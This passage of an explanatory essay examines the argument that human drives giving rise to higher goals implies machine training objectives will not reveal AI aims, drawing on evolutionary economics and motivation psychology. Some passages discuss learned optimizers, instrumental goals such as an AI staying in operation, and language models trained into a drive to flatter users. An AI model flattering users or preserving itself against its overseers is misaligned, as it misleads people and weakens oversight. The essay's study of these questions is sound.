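# From Human Instincts to Higher Goals: The Analogy and What It Says About the Goals of Machines

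## The argument from instincts to machine goals

People start life with a few simple motives. A newborn seeks food and warmth without being taught, and sexual desire follows some years later. Yet adults spend their lives on cathedrals, theorems and campaigns against slavery, and a few take vows that forbid them to satisfy the motives they began with. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) see this as a warning about machines. Designers specify something simple, such as a rule to follow or a score to raise, but if human history is any guide, that specification may be a poor clue to what the machine will eventually try to do.

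The comparison is part of the study of alignment, the branch of AI research that studies how to build systems whose aims match those of the people who build and use them. A basic drive, or instinct, is an inborn motive such as hunger. A higher goal is an aim that people hold for its own sake and that is not the direct object of any basic drive, such as proving a theorem. A low-level instruction is anything designers directly specify for a machine, whether a rule, a training objective or a reward signal. The argument has four premises.

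1. The basic drives are few, and none of them mentions the higher goals.
2. The higher goals nevertheless grew out of the drives.
3. So someone who knew only the drives could not have foretold the higher goals.
4. A machine stands to its low-level instructions as a person stands to the basic drives.

The conclusion is that a machine's low-level instructions do not reveal the aims it will later have.

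The inference in premise 3 is hasty. No list of human drives includes cooking, yet an observer who knew that people get hungry and that heat softens tough roots might well have guessed that they would cook. Premise 1 is also open to doubt, because people may have more inborn drives than hunger, warmth and sex. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) lists building nests, forming alliances, arguing persuasively and discovering important truths among the things that organisms evolved to find rewarding. If that is right, a mathematician's pleasure in a proof stems from an inborn pleasure in discovering truths, and is closer to instinct than it seems.

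### Two gaps

Natural selection favoured those of a chef's ancestors who passed on more of their genes, so reproductive success is the selection criterion, meaning what the process actually favours. The chef inherited hunger and a liking for sweet and fatty food, but hunger is not about offspring. Over twenty years she became devoted to her craft. She will pour away a sauce that any hungry person would gladly eat, and work through her own dinner to get the next one right.

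The first gap is between reproduction and hunger, and the second is between hunger and the chef's devotion to the craft. Natural selection opened the first over many generations. The second opened within one lifetime, through apprenticeship and practice in a culture that already had restaurants. Either gap can occur without the other. A man who eats ice cream until it ruins his health shows only the first. He does what hunger prompts in a world where it no longer serves reproduction, and he has acquired no new aim. Even if hunger had always served reproduction perfectly, the chef's devotion would still need explaining.

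Most writing on alignment has concerned the first gap since Yudkowsky's blog posts brought the comparison into the field. His *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (November 2007), which built on a phrase from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, is about taste buds that suited a world of scarce sugar and fat but now steer people towards cookies. *Thou Art Godshatter* followed two days later, with contraception as its main example. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the comparison a technical vocabulary and used the decision not to have children as an illustration, though they warned in a footnote that they meant evolution only as "an evocative analogy". Quintin Pope went further in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, calling it a bad analogy for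 how AI training produces capabilities. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later presented the comparison to general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) highlights their emphasis on unpredictability, with the peacock's tail, sucralose and rollercoasters as examples. The version that begins from eating and shelter has no established author. A forum post, *evolution is probably not what you think it is*, quotes a similar version from an unnamed bestseller, but that version treats pursuing food and building homes as departures from replication, so it is also an example of the first gap.

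The argument from instincts starts from the drives, so it depends on the second gap. The examples of cookies and contraception give it little support. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky wrote about taste buds and still hold that a careful observer with a good list of human drives could have forecast most of what people came to care about. The better evidence concerns how adults acquire their values, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in the online supplement to their book. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they trace a person's values through the arguments and experiences that person's society exposes them to, and they imagine two aliens trying to forecast human values by looking at early apes.

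### What "do not reveal" can mean

The weakest reading of the conclusion is that the later aims are not in the list of instructions. This is nearly always true and seldom alarming. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an everyday example in Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*. Evolution gave him hunger, and he worked out that he could satisfy it by opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. Fridges are not specified in his genes, but anyone who knew about both hunger and fridges would not be surprised by the behaviour.

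A stronger reading is that nobody could predict the aims from the instructions. The strength of this claim depends on what else the forecaster knows. Premise 3 imagines someone who knows only the drives. A forecaster who also understood how human brains learn, or how children copy their elders, might do much better, and the engineers who train a machine know more about it than its training objective.

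In *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some of a machine's behaviour would be predictable even if we knew nothing about its terminal goals. They use a standard distinction from decision theory. A terminal goal is something wanted for its own sake, like fun. An instrumental goal is something wanted because it helps to get something else. For example, people manufacture plastic because it is useful, not because they love it. Machines with the goals of calculating digits of pi, making diamonds, or keeping their own reward buttons pressed would all benefit from factories and from staying in operation. Yudkowsky and Soares think the predictable behaviour is also the dangerous part, so they aren't reassured by uncertainty about terminal goals.

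The later aims may also conflict with the instructions, which is the possibility that worries designers most. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Alexander gives the example of a monk who swears celibacy although evolution optimized his brain for reproduction. The monk's vow conflicts with both the selection criterion and an inborn drive. The chef's devotion conflicts with her hunger only mildly, during an evening's service. A mathematician's work on a theorem hardly conflicts with hunger at all, since the mathematician stops for lunch and then goes back to work.

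A machine might acquire a goal that its designers neither put in nor foresaw, and that goal might do no harm to their purpose. Conflict can also be predictable. Sucralose satisfies the taste for sugar but supplies none of the calories that made the taste useful. Once chemists could make a sweetener without calories, anyone who knew that people like sweet things could have forecast its sales. Evidence for one reading of "do not reveal" is therefore not evidence for the others, and writers who go from "we did not put that goal in" to "the goal will work against us" need a further argument.

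### Cities, cathedrals and refrigerators

Much of Premise 2's appeal comes from the scale of what people have made. Some of that evidence does not count, because people can achieve something, in the sense of bringing it about, without it having been anybody's goal. A city can arise this way. Farmers bring grain to a river crossing because prices are good there, a smith settles near the farmers, a lord builds a wall to protect his tolls, and three centuries later there is a city. Everyone involved wanted something ordinary. A cathedral is better evidence, because somebody had to want that building, although the masons may have wanted only their wages.

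Writers on AI also confuse an observer's description of where a process ends up with an individual's pursuit of a goal, in which the individual corrects its own deviations from the path. Richer (2021), in *Will AI create a new form of life?*, accuses the physicist Max Tegmark of this confusion, citing his remark that the "goal" of thermodynamics is an increase in entropy.

Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar distinction for machines, between the purpose for which someone optimized a system and the goal, if any, that the system itself optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not trying to do so. Its designer searched through possible tools for one that would work. On their definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Whether a machine fits this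 definition depends on its internal structure, and its behaviour does not settle the question. Even an impressive record of results therefore does not establish what a system's goals are.

*evolution is probably not what you think it is* argues that evolution has no goal and that things that copy themselves more simply become more common. "Selection criterion" is a name for this regularity. People who use contraception therefore go against nobody's intentions, whereas a machine that departs from its training objective may well go against its designers' intentions.

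Once the unintended outcomes are set aside, much of what remains is new means to old ends, such as Alexander's fridge. Yudkowsky suggests that when our ancestors first became able to reason about consequences, they used the ability to get the rewards they already sought, mainly calories and sex. Ploughs, granaries and supermarkets are very different from foraging, and an observer who knew only about hunger would have had trouble picturing them. But they serve the same end as foraging, and only a new end would widen the second gap.

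One way to tell instrumental goals from ends is to see whether they outlast their usefulness. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, instrumental goals in a well-functioning mind do not. Suppose the chef inherits a fortune, closes the restaurant and still spends her mornings on the sauce. Cooking has then probably become an end for her. The test is not conclusive, because she may want her friends' admiration, and Yudkowsky counts the pursuit of social status among the wants that evolution left in us. A determined sceptic could redescribe many higher goals as indirect ways of satisfying inborn ones. Premise 2 needs at least some higher goals that can't be explained this way. A hermit whom nobody admires is a better candidate than a celebrated chef, though the hermit may also be hoping for a reward in heaven.

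### What designers specify

Premise 4 depends on what a low-level instruction is in practice, and in current AI it is rarely a command. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build general-purpose systems by deep learning, in which a model learns from examples instead of following hand-written steps. The model is a large network of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. Each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm changes the weights slightly to improve its performance.

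Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A language model learns to predict human text, and a number called the loss measures how far off its predictions are. Post-training then shapes the resulting base model for use. One of its methods is reinforcement learning: the model produces an answer or takes an action, it receives a number called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward may reflect what human raters prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. The term "reward" is a little misleading, because developers don't give the model anything to enjoy. Whether a model comes to want high rewards is a separate question from whether rewards shaped it.

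Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training ends, a model's behaviour depends on whatever training left in the weights, and no longer directly on the training objective. Alexander relies on the same distinction to answer people who say that a language model "only predicts the next word". Developers can, however, place a written rule in front of the model every time it acts. "Low-level instruction" therefore covers things that relate to a machine's behaviour in quite different ways, and premise 4 may hold for some of them and fail for others.

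It is also uncertain which part of the human story a training objective resembles. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to natural selection. Training often reinforced language models for flattering users, and the models ended up with something like a basic drive to flatter, which Yudkowsky and Soares liken to a squirrel's urge to hoard nuts. Here the reward corresponds to reproduction and the urge to flatter corresponds to hunger, so the example shows a first gap, between the reward and the drive it produced. Premise 4 instead treats the instruction as the counterpart of hunger. A machine counterpart of the chef would need a further aim that had grown out of the urge to flatter and that the machine pursued for its own sake.

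Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that language models have anything like instincts. On this account, organisms have values because they must constantly maintain themselves or die. Their instincts are internal substitutes for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. A language model does not maintain itself. It produces outputs for other people and takes its goals from their prompts, so it has no instinct, such as hunger, from which a higher goal could develop.

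This is a persuasive account of where needs come from, but a less persuasive account of goals in general, since a system can pursue a goal that someone else gave it and pick up instrumental goals along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a robot fetching coffee that has no fear of death but still avoids an oncoming truck, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if the truck crushed it. Developers already build AI agents, systems that plan and use tools with little supervision, to pursue goals that users set in ordinary language. Even if Heylighen is right about where those goals come from, premise 4 can still be true, provided that a goal supplied by a user can become one that the system keeps after the user has stopped asking for it.

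## Why natural selection produced drives and not a wish for offspring

Understanding why animals have hunger makes it easier to judge whether a machine could have anything like it. Biologists call an organism's success in passing on its genes fitness, or inclusive fitness when they also count its effects on its relatives' reproduction. Since natural selection favours whatever raises fitness, it seems odd that animals don't simply want descendants and treat food, warmth and sex as means to them. An animal that wanted only descendants would have no reason to overeat, or to court a mate it knew to be sterile. The first gap is the difference between this imaginary animal and real ones.

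### Animals that carry out adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, hold that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a feature that spread because it helped its earlier bearers reproduce. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, stresses that the feature must have caused the reproductive success. Some individuals always have more offspring than others, often by luck, but natural selection occurs only where differences in design cause the difference in numbers. Selection therefore acts on designs through their average results over many lives, and can't adjust one animal's behaviour to suit its particular situation.

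People who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients don't begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* argues that they would if taste buds were fitness maximisers.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the same account of squirrels. Ancestral squirrels that tended to hide nuts were slightly more likely to survive the winter and mate in spring, and over many generations this slight tendency became a compulsion. A squirrel can act on it without any idea of winter. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a few studies in which squirrels failed to recover more than 70 percent of the nuts they had hidden, apparently because they forgot where most of them were. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since an animal with a plan can also forget. Their example of beavers is better evidence. Beavers plug holes when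 they hear running water, but they ignored plainly visible leaks that experimenters had silenced. An animal that built dams to hold back water would have cared about those leaks.

The taste for sugar is a proxy, meaning something that correlated with the selection criterion in past conditions but may not in new ones. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this proxy was easier to produce than a taste for nutrition itself, because a few genetic changes could connect the sensation of sweetness to an existing reward system. For an animal to desire nutrition itself, its genes would have had to supply a concept of health, knowledge of which foods promote it, and a link between that knowledge and appetite.

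This explains why animals that can't reason about the future have simple drives. It is less clear why the drives persist in an animal that can. Humans know that eating keeps them alive and that they have to be alive to have children, yet they still enjoy food for its own sake.

### Stand-ins for natural selection

The psychologist Donald Campbell used the term "vicarious selectors" for inner substitutes for natural selection, such as the bitter taste of a poisonous berry. Heylighen traces them back to the first cells, whose membranes let some molecules in and kept others out. A bacterium can also change direction when the food around it becomes scarcer or the poison more concentrated.

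Taste and pain let an animal judge things that have already reached its body. Sight and hearing work at a distance. A bat, for example, can tell an insect from an obstacle in the dark by its echo. Imagination works even earlier. Someone who knows what thorns feel like can look at a bush, picture the scratches and walk round it. Heylighen adds learned associations, concepts, methods of reasoning and social norms, which help people avoid dangers that nobody can yet perceive.

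Campbell saw these selectors as a nested hierarchy. Those that evolved later are generally more abstract and anticipate more distant outcomes, which compensates for the crudeness of the older ones. Any selector can be wrong, as when a sweet fruit is poisonous, but natural selection removes only the animals that make such mistakes systematically. Heylighen also stresses that the organism never combines these judgements into a single score, so nothing in the hierarchy corresponds to a wish for fitness.

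The upper end of this hierarchy needs more argument than the lower end. Natural selection directly shaped the cell membrane and the sense of taste. It also shaped the human capacity to learn norms, but the content of a norm comes from other people and can work against reproduction, as a vow of celibacy does. A norm can stand in for natural selection only where something keeps what the norm favors aligned with what natural selection favors. Taste was kept aligned because animals that ate the wrong things died.

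### Why it pays to value food for itself

Campbell's account shows why an animal needs inner standards, but in principle these could have been a single wish for offspring, plus the ability to work out how to fulfil it. Economists have tried to explain why natural selection produced drives instead. They define utility as how strongly a creature values an outcome, assume that the creature picks the option with the highest expected utility, and ask which utilities would have led creatures to leave the most descendants.

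Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, borrows a metaphor from the theory of the firm. An owner who can't watch the daily business hires a manager who knows it well, and designs the manager's pay so that their interests match. Here nature is the owner and the individual animal is the manager. The animal knows things that no inherited instruction could contain, such as which trees are in fruit this week, but it could not gather in one life the evidence contained in its ancestry. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, give the example of mates with compatible immune systems, who appear to smell good to each other. Nobody is born knowing that immune compatibility matters to the health of children, but liking the smell can lead people to choose compatible mates without that knowledge.

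Robson argues that an animal has too few offspring to learn from them which choices were good. Robson and Robalino (2025) give a simple example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A yields one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, an average of 5/3. Option B reverses these probabilities and averages 4/3. An animal with no inborn preference tries each option once, then commits to whichever gave more offspring, choosing at random if they tie. It ends up with B a third of the time, so its average after committing is 14/9, or about 1.56. An animal born with a preference for A averages about 1.67 and never has to experiment.

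*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) models a "bandit problem", in which an individual chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing two slot machines. Each choice yields food at some rate, and each rate of food yields offspring at some rate. An individual whose utility for food matches food's effect on offspring can do as well as possible by following a simple rule that requires no beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that does as well as possible whatever the payoffs turn out to be must, in effect, assign food this same utility.

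Robson compares this with the chess computer Deep Blue. The machine could look only a limited number of moves ahead, so it scored the positions it reached by the pieces left on the board and their arrangement. Only checkmate wins a chess game, so a queen has no value in itself, but a player who can't see as far ahead as checkmate plays better by valuing queens.

### An illustration with noisy beliefs

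In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) assume that the animal reasons imperfectly about consequences instead of learning by trial and error. The illustration below takes its set-up from one of their examples, and the survival figures are calculated from that set-up.

An animal finds some food. If it eats, its chance of living to breed is *p*, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, depending on the danger nearby. The animal can judge *p* accurately. If it walks away, its chance is always one in three, but the animal doesn't know this. Its guess, *s*, is random and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An animal that cares only about breeding will eat whenever *p* is greater than *s*. Another animal cares about breeding just as much but also enjoys eating, and the enjoyment is worth a third as much to it as breeding.

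| Animal | Eats when | Lives to breed |
|---|---|---|
| Values only breeding | *p* > *s* | 50.0% |
| Also values eating | *p* + 1/3 > *s* | 52.5% |
| Values eating so much that it always eats | always | 50.0% |
| Values only breeding and knows the true odds | *p* > 1/3 | 55.6% |

An animal that enjoys its food leaves more offspring than one that thinks only of breeding. The advantage looks small, but it compounds. If the two types start in equal numbers and all survivors leave equally many young, the food-lovers outnumber the others by about eleven to one after fifty generations. Too strong an appetite cancels the whole advantage, because the animal then ignores danger it can plainly see.

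Without a taste for food, the animal is undecided when *p* equals its guess *s*. In those cases *p* averages one half, while walking away actually offers only one third, so the push towards eating that the taste provides helps on average. With the taste, the animal is undecided when *s* exceeds *p* by one third. In those cases *p* averages exactly one third, the same as walking away offers, so no further push would help.

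Samuelson and Swinkels prove a general version. Let Δ be the true difference in the chance of success between taking an option and refusing it, δ the animal's estimate of Δ, and *y* the utility the animal attaches to the act itself. The best value of *y* satisfies E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0, which means the animal should be undecided exactly where a perfect reasoner with the same information would be. In the illustration, the expected true difference is 1/6 + δ/2, so *y* = 1/3. If the animal's estimates are right on average when it is undecided, the best *y* is zero, and the animal should care about breeding alone.

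Samuelson and Swinkels argue that better beliefs would not be a simpler remedy, because one way of processing information has to serve for many situations and can't be right in all of them. Mutation can also change a liking far more easily than it can install a fact. Some animals like carrots a little more than others do, and selection can favour the more successful liking, however complicated the route from carrots to healthy young. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and everything it does in the body would take vastly more trial and error, and an animal could not discover these links for itself in time to use them.

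### What the models predict about drives

On this theory, the strength of a drive depends on the mistakes the animal would make without it, not just on how important its object is. Courtship needs no utility of its own if the animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. At the other extreme, the animal's own judgment is almost worthless. People can resist the urge to blink or cough only briefly, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is because a person rarely has good reason to resist for longer.

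Premise 3 of the argument from instincts is that nobody could have foretold the later aims. It concerns the step from drives to higher goals, but the earlier step, from the selection criterion to the drives, is partly predictable. Someone who knew what ancestral animals needed, and what they couldn't learn in one lifetime, could have forecast strong feelings about food and sex. Samuelson and Swinkels make a forecast of this kind when they suggest that people will especially fear dangers they can't safely learn about by experience. The exact form of a drive is harder to predict because it depends on which cues happened to be available.

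The theory also accounts for temptation. A hunter can learn a good deal about this year's migration routes, but can learn little from years of plenty about whether famine will come next year. It therefore makes sense for hunters to trust their own judgement more about whether to go hunting than about whether to leave a steak uneaten. Samuelson and Swinkels show that a utility function can produce this difference by making an animal feel worse when it refuses food in front of it. Someone with such a utility function will put the cashews back in the pantry to avoid wanting them. In the model, this kind of inner conflict was useful from the start, whereas many writers blame it on modern abundance.

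Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, an early version of a paper published in 2007, ask what shape the reward should have. They treat happiness as an instrument for comparing options, but one that has a maximum and a minimum and can't separate options whose expected happiness is nearly the same. It therefore works best if it is most sensitive around the result the person can realistically hope for. In their basic model, happiness jumps from its minimum to its maximum at a threshold, and the threshold moves. A fruit-gatherer who has had a run of good days, or whose neighbours are currently doing well, needs a bigger haul to feel equally pleased. If the neighbours keep doing well, their effect on the threshold fades.

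This happiness still rewards tangible things, such as wealth, health, sex and the well-being of friends and family, and not gene replication. But you couldn't tell from even a complete list of a person's drives how much of anything would satisfy that person, because that depends on the person's past and on the neighbours.

### What the models leave open

These models describe the design that selection would eventually reach in a stable environment, not what happened in any actual lineage, and their talk of nature designing utilities is an acknowledged metaphor. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that human behaviour looks somewhat different once those ideas are included. The models do resolve the apparent paradox by showing that caring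 about food for its own sake can be the better way to leave descendants, even for an animal that can think about descendants.

The explanation is that animals can't know enough to pursue offspring directly. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that if an animal fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world, a simple desire for as many descendants as possible would do strictly better than one mixed with a love of food and sex. The first gap is therefore a result of selection working on creatures with this limitation, not a general law of selection. The lesson applies to another kind of selection only as far as the same limitation does.

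"As many descendants as possible" can also mean different things. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a lineage whose members all face the same conditions in each generation. In 80 percent of generations, only those who take one action reproduce, and in the other 20 percent, only those who take the alternative do. Each individual has the best chance of reproducing if it always takes the first action, but if they all do so, the lineage dies out in the first generation that favours the alternative. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80 percent of its members take the first action and 20 percent take the alternative, even though any one member then reproduces only 68 percent of the time. Under these conditions, selection would work against individuals who single-mindedly maximised their own expected offspring.

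### Higher incomes, fewer children

All this applies to ancestral conditions, in which the drives served reproduction reasonably well. Rayo and Robson think people today readily give up expected offspring for other things. Their main evidence is the demographic transition, the period in which incomes rose while birth rates fell. If people were trying to have as many descendants as possible, they should have spent some of the extra money on more children.

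A possible reply is that parents who have few children may still be pursuing fitness. They can give each child more education and a larger inheritance, and if those advantages last, a small family might produce more descendants in the long run.

Falling birth rates alone can't rule out this explanation. Rayo and Robson adjust the number of offspring for quality throughout their paper, and they call the demographic transition only prima facie evidence. A direct test would follow large and small families for several generations and count their descendants. Even if the small families had more, that wouldn't show that the parents had been aiming at descendants, since people also want their children to do well for the children's own sake.

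### Are people misaligned with evolution?

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares relies less on birth rates than on offers that people would refuse. One offer would replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that did the same evolutionary job better, by calculation. Another would have you die now so that your atoms could be made into something that spread your genes as effectively as those atoms possibly could. A creature that cared only about inclusive fitness would gladly accept both. Soares grants that many people want children and love them dearly, but he doubts that they care about their children's genomes as such. He thinks parents would go on loving children who somehow had no genomes.

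Jacob Cannell (2023) replies in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that Soares focuses on a detail of human design and ignores how successful humans have been in evolutionary terms. By Cannell's estimate, they have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence tended to turn creatures against reproduction, there should be traces of species that became clever, built cities and then died out for lack of interest in breeding, but there are none. He adds that people have had something like condoms for at least 5,000 years, and that the old nobility, with its talk of bloodlines, seems to have consciously pursued something close to fitness.

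The missing ruins are weak evidence, because humans are the only species known to have built cities, and one success is too few to judge the odds. Commenters on the post also objected to how Cannell measures success. Selection within a species raises the relative frequency of genes, and a gene can become more common even while the population shrinks. The commenter TekhneMakre imagined a gene that makes its carriers breed slightly more, while every copy of it makes the whole species breed slightly less. The gene spreads until everybody has it, even if the species then goes extinct. Cannell answered that selection also acts on larger groups, and that humans do well by any reasonable measure. That may be true, but it concerns only results, and a species can multiply enormously while hardly any of its members care about gene frequencies.

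In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Kaj Sotala (2023) rejects the terms of the debate, arguing that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't something selection aims at. He imagines breeding moths for pale wings, starting with 100 moths that carry 120 copies of a gene variant for light colour and 80 of one for dark. All the light moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The next generation has 5,400 copies of the light variant and 2,600 of the dark, so the variants' fitnesses are 45 and 32.5. These numbers measure how much the breeder favoured one variant over the other, but the breeder wanted pale moths, and it would be strange to say that the aim was high fitness. *Concepts of fitness and selection* reaches a similar view after comparing four definitions of fitness.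 Under each of them, fitness can measure the intensity of selection, which is why biologists can state the basic theory without mentioning fitness.

In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Soot from factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, and cleaner air later gave the advantage back to pale ones. Some bacteria produce a toxin together with its antidote. Once all their rivals are immune, the toxin wastes energy and selection removes it. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears too, which makes the toxin useful again. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. When some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, trees replace the bushes, but the trees then shade one another and bear less fruit than the bushes did.

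Sotala concludes that people still largely have the goals that selection gave them. The desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, and people also want to have children and look after them. Long before contraception, people limited the size of their families by infanticide and neglect. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that modern life resembles foraging in this respect. If so, low birth rates may result from the same desires in new circumstances.

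This is a good correction to the idea that contraception broke a previously reliable link. But Sotala also describes a creature that weighs children against other things it wants, and so concedes what Soares set out to show. Soares, in turn, admits that evolution can't want anything. They disagree mainly about whether "misaligned" is a fair word for people whose drives have stayed much the same while the consequences of acting on them have changed.

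## How a person comes to want things that no instinct names

Philosophers were trying to explain the second gap, between basic drives and higher goals, long before anyone worried about machines. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill held that happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing people desire as an end. He therefore had to explain why people also want money, fame and virtue, and why some want these things more than comfort.

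### Mill's miser

Mill explained such desires by association. People at first want money only for what it buys, but because it helps them get nearly everything else they want, they come to want it for itself. The desire to own money can become stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing as the desires that money once served fade. Mill thought the same was largely true of power and fame, although they also bring some immediate pleasure. He thought that people also first want virtue only as a means, for the pleasure it leads to and the pain it prevents.

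To reconcile this with his theory, Mill said that money had become a part of the miser's happiness. That makes the theory very hard to refute, because anything a person comes to want for its own sake will count as a part of happiness. But the psychological claim that something wanted only as a means can become an end doesn't depend on the theory, and that claim is what premise 2 of the argument from instincts requires.

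Mill described a second process, habit, by which a person of settled virtue keeps to a purpose without thinking of the pleasure in it, even after the pleasure has dwindled. He called the will the child of desire and said that it leaves its parent's control only to come under that of habit. So someone may persist in a thing because it has become attractive or merely because persisting has become routine, and an observer may not be able to tell which.

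### Working for poker chips

Mill relied on observing himself and other people. In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists tried to turn association into a mechanism they could test on animals. Clark Hull of Yale, in his *Principles of Behavior* (1943), started from primary drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain, which arise from bodily needs. Whatever reduces a drive strengthens the behaviour that came just before. A neutral thing that regularly accompanies food or relief becomes a secondary reinforcer, which can strengthen behaviour by itself. Hull's followers also spoke of secondary drives, such as an animal's fear of a place where it has been hurt.

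John Wolfe's experiments, published in 1936, became the standard illustration. Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees to use a slot machine that delivered one grape for each poker chip, as the magazine Natural History recounted in 1947. The chimpanzees then worked to earn chips. In another test, they went 16 hours without food or without water, then chose between yellow chips that bought water and black chips that bought peanuts (DeFulio et al., 2014). They generally preferred the chips that bought what they lacked. The chips had become attractive, but their appeal still depended on the need they served, which is not true of the miser's coins.

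Natural History also described an animal named Trader, who sometimes offered an experimenter worthless yellow chips, usually just after a large helping of his favourite food. The magazine concluded that Trader enjoyed making a deal for its own sake. But he may just have had little reason to check which chip he was holding when he was full.

Temporal-difference learning, a method that engineers use to train machines and neuroscientists use to model the brain, gives the idea of secondary reinforcement an exact form. The learner keeps an estimate, *V*, of how much reward will follow from each situation. When it moves from one situation to the next, it calculates an error:

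δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(current)

Here *r* is the reward the learner has just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds αδ to *V*(current), where α sets the speed of learning. Suppose a chimpanzee presses a lever, receives a token and exchanges it for food worth 100. Let γ be 1, α be one half, and both estimates start at zero. After the fifth trial the experimenter stops supplying food, but the lever still yields a token.

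| Trial | Food? | Value of lever | Value of token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | yes | 25 | 75 |
| 3 | yes | 50 | 88 |
| 5 | yes | 81 | 97 |
| 6 | no | 89 | 48 |
| 7 | no | 69 | 24 |
| 8 | no | 46 | 12 |
| 10 | no | 18 | 3 |

The lever gains no value on the first trial, because the token it produces is not yet worth anything to the animal. On the second trial it gains value from the token alone. A means can therefore acquire value from another means, and a long chain of means can lie between the animal's work and its food. The lever's value rises even on trial 6, because the animal presses it before finding out that the token can no longer be exchanged for food. At that point the chimpanzee would still work eagerly for a worthless token, though four trials later it would hardly press the lever.

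Secondary reinforcement explains how new wants begin, but it predicts that they will fade when the original reward stops. If Mill's miser came to love coins this way, his love would shrink each time he counted them and bought nothing.

### Motives that outlive their origins

The Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport thought that adult motives commonly outlive the rewards that started them. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued against theorists who traced every adult interest to a few instincts. William McDougall, for instance, attributed the collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac, the philanthropist's kindness and the mother's care to one parental instinct. Allport replied that an adult motive is connected to its origin only historically, as a tree is to the seed that no longer feeds it. He called this independence functional autonomy.

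One of his examples is a former sailor who went to sea to earn a living. He is now a rich banker, but he craves the sea more than ever. Another is a student who takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and ends up absorbed in the subject for life. A third is a young mother who looks after an unwanted child because she fears the neighbours and the law. She comes to love the child, and she stands by him even when he grows up to be a criminal and the neighbours criticize her for indulging him.

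Allport backed these stories with experiments. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when full. Rats trained on a long path to food kept to it for a time after they had learned a shorter one. One experimenter twice put an irritating coating on rats' ears. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no irritation, but the rats were still making many more cleaning movements than usual.

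These results fit Mill's account of habit better than his account of money, since a rat that takes the long path may not want that path. Allport's evidence from interrupted tasks supports premise 2 better. When an experimenter stopped people partway through a task, they went back to it even against considerable opposition, and even trivial tasks could bother them until they were done. These people overcame obstacles to reach a goal that no instinct names and that they may have adopted only minutes before. But such a goal usually lasts only until the task is finished.

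Behaviourists explained persistence differently, arguing that old cues keep setting off old behaviour. An angler who has always fished in fine weather may feel the urge to fish whenever the barometer rises. Allport answered that this leaves too much to chance. People with a strong interest look for occasions to pursue it and pick out things related to it. For example, people who care about art notice more of the art news when they scan a paper.

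McDougall raised a harder objection. If a skill can become a motive through use, the most practised skills should be the strongest motives, yet hardly anyone has a passion for getting dressed. Allport conceded the point and narrowed his claim to skills that a person has not yet perfected. A child learning to talk will talk for the sake of talking, and a new driver longs to drive, but once the skill is automatic it just serves other purposes. Art, science, religion and love are never finished, so they keep motivating the people who take them up.

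This fits the chef, whose sauce can always be better, and the miser, for whom no sum is enough. It fits the banker's longing for the sea less well, because he has nothing to complete at sea. Allport also doesn't explain why unfinished work bothers people. If people are born finding progress pleasant, the chef's devotion still depends partly on an inborn motive.

### Why some acquired wants might last

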